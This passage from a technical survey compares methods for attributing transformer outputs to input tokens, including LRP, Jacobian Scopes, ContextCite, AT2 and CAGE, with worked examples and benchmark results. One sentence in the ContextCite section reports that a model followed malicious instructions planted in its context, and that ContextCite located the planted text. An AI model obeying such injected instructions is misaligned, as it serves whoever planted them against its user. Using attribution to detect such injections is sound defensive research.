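Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network one operation at a time. It begins with the output as the total relevance and divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs. If unit j computes a weighted sum z(j) = Σ w(j,i) x(i), the standard rule gives input i

R(i) = Σ w(j,i) x(i) R(j) / (z(j) + ε)

The sum runs over the units j that use input i, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An input that supplies a quarter of a unit's sum gets a quarter of that unit's relevance. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

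These rules are designed for conservation, meaning that the total relevance is the same in every layer. If conservation holds, the relevance of the input tokens adds up to the output.

Attention contains operations that these rules do not cover well. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new ones. When two activations are multiplied together, such as an attention weight and a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. For a softmax with scores s(i) and weights A(i), the rule is

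R(s(i)) = s(i) · (R(A(i)) − A(i) Σ R(A(j)))

AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is the same as gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. For normalisation, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance on unchanged.

The earlier three-token head illustrates these rules. It had scores of 2, 1 and 0, values of 1, 0 and 4, and an output of 1.025.

| Token | Relevance of value | Relevance of attention weight | Relevance of score |
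|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.017 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |

AttnLRP gives the second token's score negative relevance because that token takes attention weight from the others. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values, so the second token receives none.

The rule multiplies by the score, so the third token's score of 0 gets zero relevance, even though the output is most sensitive to that score.

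The values and scores together receive 0.370 of the original 1.025. The other 0.655 goes to a constant term, since a softmax produces equal weights even when all its scores are zero. Achtibat and colleagues count this term as preserved relevance, but it never reaches an input token.

Positional encodings can break conservation too. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave positional encodings no relevance, so they failed to attribute the part of the output that depends on word order. For other attention designs, *HiLRP* (2026) sorts the operations into four types and assigns a rule to each type that needs one, so a new design built from the same types needs no new derivation.

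### Splitting a product

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show that conservation alone does not determine how much relevance each input receives. A network that first multiplies 2 by 3 splits the 24 equally between the number 4 and the intermediate result, whose 12 is then split into 6 for the number 2 and 6 for the number 3. A network that first multiplies 3 by 4 gives 12 to the number 2 instead. The table adds the other methods for comparison.

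| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 5.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 23 |
| LRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Effect of setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Conservation guarantees that the scores in both LRP rows sum to 24, but it doesn't determine how that total is split among the inputs. LRP splits it differently for the two networks even though they compute the same function, so it violates implementation invariance, the principle that scores should depend only on the function a model computes. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this principle.

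You and colleagues also trained two small attention networks without softmax to recognise handwritten digits, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores. But the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still poorly identify what the model uses. In standard attention, the softmax between the two products prevents this particular reordering.

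### Which rules work better

To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia |
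|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but for the vision transformer it also used a different rule for linear layers, which reduces noise. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the new attention rules account for little of AttnLRP's lead on that model. The linear-layer rule has a setting, γ, that researchers still have to tune.

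On question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, a model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the token that AttnLRP ranked highest was in the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, a more standard model, AttnLRP scored 94 percent and CP-LRP 91 percent. The test assumes that the model relies on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

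You et al. got a different ranking when they compared the attribution scores with the effect of masking one word at a time. For a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. The softmax rule is a local approximation, and masking a word is a large change, so using the rule to pass relevance through the attention scores can give worse results than ignoring that route.

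### Turning a vector into a number

Each of these methods explains a single number, but a hidden vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. If it has d entries, its derivative with respect to one input token is a d-by-d matrix, which takes d backward passes to compute. To get one score per token, researchers must either choose a scalar target, such as the hidden vector's component along one direction, or reduce the matrix to a norm.

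Suppose small changes to tokens A, B and C move a two-entry hidden vector by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the target is the first entry, A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1. If the target is the second entry, only B has a nonzero score. Taking the norm of each change, as in Hidden Token Attribution, gives all three tokens a score of 1, even though the changes from A and C cancel. The norm identifies tokens that affect the vector in any way. Scoring the changes along one direction instead identifies tokens that affect a single property of the vector. Tracing a sparse-autoencoder feature works this way, with the feature's activation as the target.

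The input side requires a similar choice, because each token's starting vector also has many entries whose relevance must be combined. If two entries have relevance 5 and −5, their sum is 0 and their norm is 7.1. Summing preserves the total and its sign, while the norm prevents opposing evidence from cancelling. Kim and colleagues use the norm of AttnLRP's scores to map image features. They note that there is no one standard way to turn relevance for single neurons into a score for a vector.

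Attribution scores depend on the choice of target, even when the target is part of a model's output. In the earlier prompt about a red car and a blue house, the word "colour" probably raises the logits of both "blue" and "red". It would score highly if the target were the logit of "blue", but much lower if the target were the difference between the two logits. The first target is suited to explaining why the model named a colour at all, and the second to explaining why it chose blue over red.

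### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues build a family of methods on this choice of direction. Let y be the final hidden vector at the last position, after normalisation, and let J(t) = ∂y/∂x(t) be its derivative matrix, or Jacobian, with respect to token t. For a direction v, they define

influence(t) = ‖vᵀ J(t)‖

For small changes to x(t), this is the most that y can move along v per unit of change. One backward pass computes it for every token. The three versions differ only in v.

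**Semantic Scope** explains one logit. A matrix W converts y into logits, and v is the row of W for the chosen token, so the score is the length of that logit's plain gradient.

**Fisher Scope** explains the whole distribution of next-token probabilities. A small change in y alters this distribution by an amount that depends on the matrix

M = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

where p is the list of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of M, the direction in which a small change in y alters the distribution most. This direction accounts for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity on average. Using 256 directions improved the test results only slightly, at 256 times the number of backward passes.

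**Temperature Scope** explains the model's confidence. The logits are Wy, so for a given direction of y, a longer y makes the distribution sharper. With v set to the direction of y, the method measures each token's effect on this length. It leaves out any effect a token has on confidence by changing the direction of y. In Llama and similar models, the final normalisation scales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so the length of y varies only because these weights differ.

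Temperature Scope suits number sequences, where the model often spreads its prediction over many neighbouring values. When Llama 3.2 continued a chaotic time series, the method highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. Semantic Scope, with the correct value "84" as its target, highlighted only the inputs that raised the logit of that number.

### Ablation tests of Jacobian Scopes

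Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six language models with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from talks with English translations, and the models had to predict the last word of the translation. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log probability of the correct word fell.

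The table shows the size of the fall, combined over the three percentages. "Gradient baseline" is the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input, and "Scope" is the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope.

| Model | LAMBADA: gradient baseline | LAMBADA: Scope | Translation: gradient baseline | Translation: Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
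| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

The Scopes won by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation, the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won for Gemma 3 4B. The comparison used the better of two Scopes, which could favour them, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both baselines in 11 settings. The margins are small, at most 0.16, while removing random tokens caused falls of 0.18 to 0.42.

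When the researchers used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings. The loss on Gemma 3 4B therefore depends on how the test removes a token.

Methods that ignore the correct word predict its probability better than methods that target it. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. The difference may also come partly from what the baselines target. Both explain the logit of the correct word, but the test measures its log probability, which also depends on the logits of all competing words. The gradient of the log probability would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison includes neither it nor LRP.

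### Large models and long inputs

Pramanik and colleagues compared ten methods on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they used texts where distracting sentences separate two related words, and perturbed tokens according to their attribution scores. Integrated gradients scored 1.87 on GPT-J 6B, 1.95 on Phi-3 14B and only 0.13 on Llama 3.1 70B. Their own method, HETA, scored about 10 on all three.

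HETA multiplies a form of attention rollout by a combination of second derivatives and the measured effect of masking each token. Because HETA includes the effect of masking, its high score on a test that also perturbs tokens is less surprising.

A second test placed an irrelevant story before the passage that contained the answer, then subtracted the story's share of the attribution scores from the passage's. Integrated gradients got between −0.28 and −0.41, which means it gave the story a larger share than the passage. HETA got up to 5.10, but its attribution scores are never negative and add up to 1, so the stated formula cannot give more than 1. This makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

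Arora and colleagues tested gradient methods on the related task of finding the internal components responsible for an output, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, which trains on many examples to learn which components to keep, significantly outperformed gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. This result is for attention heads and other internal components, and may not carry over to input tokens.

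Methods that need a single backward pass take little compute. On one example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 for the forward pass. A memory-saving version of LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass however many tokens there are, whereas removing tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for each. Integrated gradients with 20 steps takes about 20 times as much compute as a single gradient, and HETA takes even more. To reduce the compute HETA needs, Pramanik and colleagues process long texts in windows of 512 tokens and, for the 70B model, calculate second derivatives in only the last six layers.

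Tracing intermediate steps on long inputs takes much more computation than scoring the input tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used LRP to study why language models fail on realistic tasks. In one set of agent tasks, the prompts for Qwen3-4B averaged 12,374 tokens. The model has 36 layers and 2,560 entries per hidden vector, so a prompt of that length produces more than a billion hidden values. Graphing the links between individual neurons is often infeasible at this length, so the study first traces relevance between whole hidden vectors and then examines neurons only in the parts that seem important.

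Longer inputs also make the scores harder to check. When You and colleagues moved from single sentences to full film reviews, CP-LRP's correlation with the effect of masking one word fell from 0.52 to 0.26. They suggest that words in longer texts overlap more in meaning, in which case masking one may change little. In a test that removed many words in order of their scores, CP-LRP reached 6.75 and AttnLRP 6.36, while ranking words by the effect of masking each one alone reached only 3.14. On long texts, low agreement with single-word masking is therefore weak evidence against a method.

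## Removing tokens and measuring the effect

Researchers remove a token, run the model again and compare the two outputs to see what happens when the token is missing altogether rather than slightly changed. This method captures the token's effect through every route in the network and needs no special rules for softmax or normalisation, but the result depends on how they remove the token.

### Four kinds of removal

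The word "removal" covers four different operations:

- Deleting a token takes it out of the input. The text becomes shorter, and every later token moves to an earlier position.
- Replacing a token puts something else in its position, such as a padding token, a zero vector or another word. The other tokens stay where they are, but the replacement has effects of its own.
- Hiding a token from all positions keeps it in the input but sets the attention scores that other positions give it to minus infinity, in every head and layer. For the rest of the model the token is gone, apart from a gap in the position numbering.
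- Hiding a token only from the answer position blocks attention from that one position. All the others can still attend to the token.

Suppose a prompt has three positions, with the word "blue" at position 1, a full stop at position 2, and the model's answer at position 3. Under a causal mask, information can move from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. Suppose also that the full stop's vector takes in the colour from position 1 in the first layer, and position 3 copies it from the full stop in the second. Hiding position 1 from position 3 blocks only the direct route between them, so the answer is still "blue" and the word seems not to matter. Hiding position 1 from all positions also blocks the route through position 2, so the colour can't reach position 3.

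*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of absorption in two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, as they completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Hiding the subject's tokens from the prompt's last position, where the model predicts the answer, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent when done within a window of middle-to-upper layers. In GPT-2, the researchers then hid all of the subject's positions except one. The prediction usually survived if the subject's last position stayed visible, and otherwise typically lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability. The subject's last position had evidently absorbed what the model needed from the earlier ones, so hiding only "Beats" from the answer position would probably suggest that the word hardly matters.

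*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an experiment that blocked most of the words after the subject from attending to it. The correct answer's average rank among the tokens promoted through those words worsened modestly, from 1,278 to 1,446, so those words had carried some information about the subject.

The effect is larger for images in a prompt. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B, a model that takes images and text, to describe 80 photographs. The image tokens came first, then the instruction "describe the image", then the description. They scored how well the objects named in the description after each intervention matched those in the original. Even interventions with hardly any effect scored only about 0.8, because matching object names is ambiguous. When the description's positions could not attend to the image, the score was still 0.4,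 so the instruction's positions must have held information about the picture. When only the instruction's positions could not attend to the image, the score was 0, although the description's positions could still attend to it directly.

Stored keys and values can preserve a hidden token's influence in the same way. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) gives the model full access to the image during earlier turns of a conversation, then blocks access for the current question. The model can still use information stored at the earlier positions, so the experiment measures its dependence on direct access to the image, which can be much smaller than its total dependence on the image.

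### Two tokens that act together

Even when a removal cuts every route, the effect of removing one token can depend on which others are present. Suppose a model outputs 1 when tokens A and B are both in the input and 0 when neither is. The table compares three ways the tokens could produce these outputs.

| Case | Only A present | Only B present | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Sum of effects | Shapley values |
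|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ and ½ |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

If both tokens are needed, removing either one destroys the output, and the two effects add up to twice the total. If either token is enough on its own, as in the earlier toy model with a maximum, removing just one has no effect.

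Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total by adding the tokens one at a time and averaging each token's contribution over every possible order. For n tokens, the value of token i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (f(S with i) − f(S))

where the sum runs over every set S of other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and f(S) is the output when only those tokens are present. If both A and B are needed, whichever comes second adds 1 and the first adds nothing. If either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second nothing. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so both get ½ in both cases.

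The values always add up to the total, but they are the same in all three rows of the table. They don't reveal whether removing A alone would change the output by 1, by ½ or not at all. The missing information is the interaction:

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction between two tokens is 1 if both are needed, −1 if either is enough and 0 if each adds half. A single score per token cannot represent this interaction. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the output can differ for each of them, so n scores cannot describe every case. Exact Shapley values generally require the output for all of these subsets. Even if whole sentences are removed instead of single tokens, a text of 98 sentences would need about 3 × 10²⁹ runs of the model.

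*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features as well as single features. In the first two cases, a score of 1 for the pair would correctly describe the joint effect, but someone must first find the right pair among many possible groups.

### Repeated evidence in documents

Long documents often contain the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) describes a report in which the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging" than in earlier elections appears in two charts and two passages of text. In one of the paper's samples, 19.5 percent of questions about long documents relied on a fact with at least one copy outside the location marked as the correct source. For questions about financial reports, the figure was 14 of 26.

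The researchers masked these locations in four models' inputs. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly and whose evidence was repeated elsewhere in the input. For 41 to 56 percent of these questions, depending on the model, the model still answered correctly when only the marked location was masked, but failed when every known copy was masked too. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect is large in all four models.

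Yuan and colleagues point out that when an input states a fact in several places, masking one location tests whether that location is necessary, while masking all copies tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. If locations A and B both state the fact, a model that reads only A but could switch to B when A is masked gives the same results as one that combines the two.

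Methods also differ in how they treat copies. Shapley values split the credit equally between two interchangeable copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) considers this a fault and proposes a method that reduces it. Splitting makes sense for measuring joint responsibility, but someone who wants a short list of distinct evidence may prefer a single copy with a high score.

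### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects of removal without testing every combination. Their method divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and works as follows:

1. Generate a response with the full context.
2. Delete a random set of sources, keeping or deleting each with equal probability, and measure how likely the model now is to produce the same response.
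3. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sources were present, and use its weights as attribution scores.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ w(i) v(i)

where p is the probability of the original response, v(i) is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, and w(i) is the source's score. The left side can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1, which a straight line would not respect. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

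The researchers tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset. With 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat removing one source at a time, gradients, text similarity and average attention weights. Average attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi. When they planted malicious instructions in a context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

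ContextCite looks for sources that cause a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and therefore gives a wrong answer, that sentence should score highly even though it does not support the answer.

Random removals partly solve the problem of redundancy. If either of two copies is enough, some of the random sets contain neither, so the fit can detect their joint effect. In a simplified version without the logarithm and the penalty, each of m interchangeable copies gets the weight

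1 / 2^(m−1)

Two copies get ½ each, as with Shapley values. But four copies get only ⅛ each, or ½ in total, because a random set of removed tokens rarely includes all four. The LASSO penalty may then reduce these small weights to zero.

### AT2

ContextCite has to run the model many times for each new response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning to predict the effects of removal from attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives source i the score

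score(i) = Σ θ(l,h) · a(l,h,i)

Here a(l,h,i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of source i, averaged over the generated tokens, and θ(l,h) is a learned coefficient for that head. The sum runs over all heads in all layers.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 random removals for each, hiding the chosen tokens from all positions. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the model's output. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but is done only once per model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. At 32 runs per response, ContextCite would reach 64,000 passes after 2,000 responses.

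On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model for each response to the effects of removing tokens many times. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, and average attention did badly on Phi. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

AT2's success shows that attention weights contain useful information about which tokens matter, but that a plain average mixes informative heads with uninformative ones. The weights alone do not show which heads are informative, so AT2 learns this from thousands of removals. This result is compatible with the proof that different attention weights can produce the same output, because AT2 uses only the weights that the trained model computes, and a head's weights can predict the effect of a removal without causing it.

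AT2 also uses only the attention from generated tokens, so it does not trace how information moved within the context beforehand. Using whole sentences as sources reduces this problem, since information that has moved from a sentence's words to its full stop is still in the same source. If information has moved into another sentence, AT2 could still attribute the output to the wrong source.

### When the model already knows the answer

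Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and asks for France's capital. Removing the sentence will probably not change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training. Either the sentence or the model's weights would be enough to supply the fact, but no change to the input can remove it from the weights.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared attribution scores before and after fine-tuning three language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The contexts mixed passages from this collection with passages the models had not been trained on. Scores shifted downwards after fine-tuning for ContextCite and two other methods based on the response's probability. The rankings also changed considerably, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

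The researchers then adapted four attribution methods to classify each passage as new to the model or already learned. None got more than 52 percent right, when guessing would get 50 percent. But this test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context, so removing a passage of either kind could be expected to reveal little.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It measures how well removal effects distinguish claims based on the documents from claims based on the model's memory, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model tested, with an uncertainty range that included chance.

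A low removal score means that the answer will change little if the passage is removed. The passage may still be relevant, and the model may still have used it, so a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A text with half its sentences missing, or an image with grey squares in it, may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The output can then change because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the removed information. For example, Geva and colleagues found that preventing the last position from attending to the first usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whatever token was in the first position. This fits the first token's role as an attention sink.

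One reply is to check whether a result holds under a milder intervention. When Geva and colleagues left the first position visible, hiding the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 40 percent instead of 60, but the effect still peaked in the same parts of the network. Removing whole sentences also tends to leave more natural text than removing single words. Researchers can also compare the result with random removals of the same size, although this corrects only for average damage and would not account for the unusual effect of removing a special token such as the first one.

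The same problem affects the insertion and deletion tests used in many of the comparisons above. These tests add or remove the highest-scoring tokens and record how the output changes. If removing the first token damages every prediction, a method that always gives that token the highest score will do well in a deletion test without identifying any evidence for the answer.

These tests can also favour methods that resemble them. Removing one source at a time is by definition the best way to find the source whose removal has the largest effect. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, and a common test checks how well scores predict the effects of further random removals. Trinh and colleagues found that ContextCite scored highest on this test in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97. This is strong evidence that ContextCite predicts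 the effects of such removals well, but weaker evidence on other questions, such as whether a passage contains the knowledge behind an answer.

Insertion and deletion can also give different results, because a source may be enough to restore an output without being necessary for it. In the cybersecurity experiment, giving Qwen3 32B only the passage ranked highest by a method called TracLLM recovered 86 percent of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context eliminated only 25 percent of the gain, so a deletion test alone would have made it look much less useful.

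### Are transformers additive?

ContextCite and AT2 both predict the effect of a removal by adding up scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) argues that additive models fit transformers poorly. Its proof compares texts made of one token repeated different numbers of times. In an additive model, each repetition adds the token's weight to the output. In a transformer without positional encodings, every copy has the same value vector and the attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average, and therefore the output, is the same for one copy as for ten.

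The proof does not directly cover most practical models. Positional encodings make the copies of a repeated token different, and a fixed start marker receives a smaller share of attention as the text grows. Either could in principle help a model count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that the later parts of the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider unrealistic. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple networks without attention learned the rule fairly well.

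As an alternative, they propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s:

output = Σ A(i) v(i), where A(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The earlier three-token attention head has this form, and removing its second token raised the output even though that token's value was 0. We need two scores, rather than one, to record that a token adds nothing itself but weakens the others.

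When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM's predictions had up to 70 percent less error than those of the next best method. But in a deletion test, SLALOM's best version had the same average result as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. An additive method such as SHAP can evidently rank tokens well even if it predicts the size of their effects less accurately. ContextCite's high rank correlations also suggest this. Those correlations concern removals from one particular text, whereas the proof concerns a single rule for all texts.

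### Limits on predicting local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

An input can have the same score in two models even though a slight increase in it lowers one model's output and raises the other's. Suppose each model has a single input, and its output is 2 at the baseline of 0 and 1 when the input is 1. Completeness then fixes the score at −1, the change in output. The first model's output might fall steadily from 2 to 1, so that a slight increase in the input lowers it further. The second model's output might fall to 0 halfway and then rise to 1, so that the same increase raises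 it.

The theorem extends this to many features. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains examples of both with the same score, so no test based on the score can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values away from the input and that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can.

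The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods could still do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but were also close to random guessing on images.

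For text, people usually want to know what happens when a token is absent, not when its vector changes slightly. Removing the token measures this directly, so the theorem is a weaker objection to this method. But a similar problem arises in the two-token example, where a Shapley value of ½ does not show whether removing the token would change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model as often as needed to answer it. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of models that are sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their own method because it learns an ordering of components by directly optimising a chosen task, and its scores need not sum to any particular total. ContextCite and AT2 also learn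 from the effects they are meant to predict. Researchers still need to test a method's predictions on removals it has not seen, because a method outside the theorem's scope can still be inaccurate.

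## Attribution when the model has written part of its own input

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, so by the time it answers, much of its input is its own text. A prompt token can then affect the answer directly or by changing what the model wrote in between.

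Suppose a prompt says that a train leaves at 3 o'clock and takes two hours, and asks when it arrives. The model writes "3 + 2 = 5" and then answers "5". If we change the 3 in the prompt to 4 but keep the written sum, the model may well copy the 5 again, so the departure time will seem not to matter. If we instead let the model rewrite the sum, the answer should become 6.

### The sampling step

An ordinary gradient misses the effect that runs through the written sum, because backpropagation over the finished text treats the written tokens as given. To write a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The next step begins from that token's fixed starting vector. A slight change to the prompt might lower the probability of "5" from 0.97 to 0.96, but the procedure will almost always still pick "5", and the starting vector will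 be the same. The derivative of that vector with respect to the prompt is therefore zero, except at the point where the choice flips and the derivative does not exist.

The gradient does include the prompt's influence through the hidden vectors at the position of "5", since these vectors also attend to the prompt and the answer can depend on the information they carry from it. It omits only the prompt's influence on which token is at that position.

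Removal methods such as ContextCite also hold the written text fixed when they measure how likely the original response still is. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice as a way to explain the specific steps a user sees. The alternative, regenerating the text many times and comparing the results, takes far more compute. The paper's method, AttriCoT, removes each prompt sentence or reasoning step in turn, measures how the log probability of every later step changes, and fits a linear model to the changes. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of steps, but each score describes a direct effect, with the text in between unchanged.

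### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, join such direct effects into chains. Their framework, CAGE, starts from any method that scores the influence of earlier tokens on one prediction. It applies this method to every generated token and collects the scores in a table T, where T(i,j) is the direct influence of token j on token i. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

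A(i,j) = max(0, T(i,j)) / Σ max(0, T(i,m))

The sum runs over all tokens m before token i. A² contains the influence that passes through one generated token, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. Adding them up gives the total influence:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A (I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after finitely many terms because each token can influence only later tokens. Attention rollout also multiplies matrices, but it does so to move from layer to layer, whereas CAGE multiplies one matrix by itself to move from token to token.

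Take a prompt with two tokens, A and B, and a model that writes one reasoning token before its answer.

| Generated token | Influence from A | Influence from B | Influence from the reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token | 0 | 1 | – |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Direct attribution to the prompt keeps only the answer's first two entries, so it names A and gives B nothing. Propagation passes the reasoning token's 0.8 on to B:

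B: 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

If the reasoning token depended equally on both prompt tokens, A would get 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and B 0.4.

Because each row of A sums to 1, the prompt tokens' scores do too. This keeps the scores from growing along a long chain, but it also discards the absolute strength of each influence. Raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.25 and 0.75, as would scores of 1 and 3. Even a word that the model would have written whatever the prompt contained is attributed entirely to the prompt, and none of it can be attributed to knowledge from training.

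Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using sentences instead of single tokens as the units of attribution. Each comparison used the same base method with and without propagation, to isolate the effect of propagation. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured the fraction of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Propagation raised this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons. It rose from 0.237 to 0.420 for removal scores on the smallest Llama model, but fell from 0.582 to 0.580 for integrated gradients on the larger Qwen model. The measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, which propagation tends to do.

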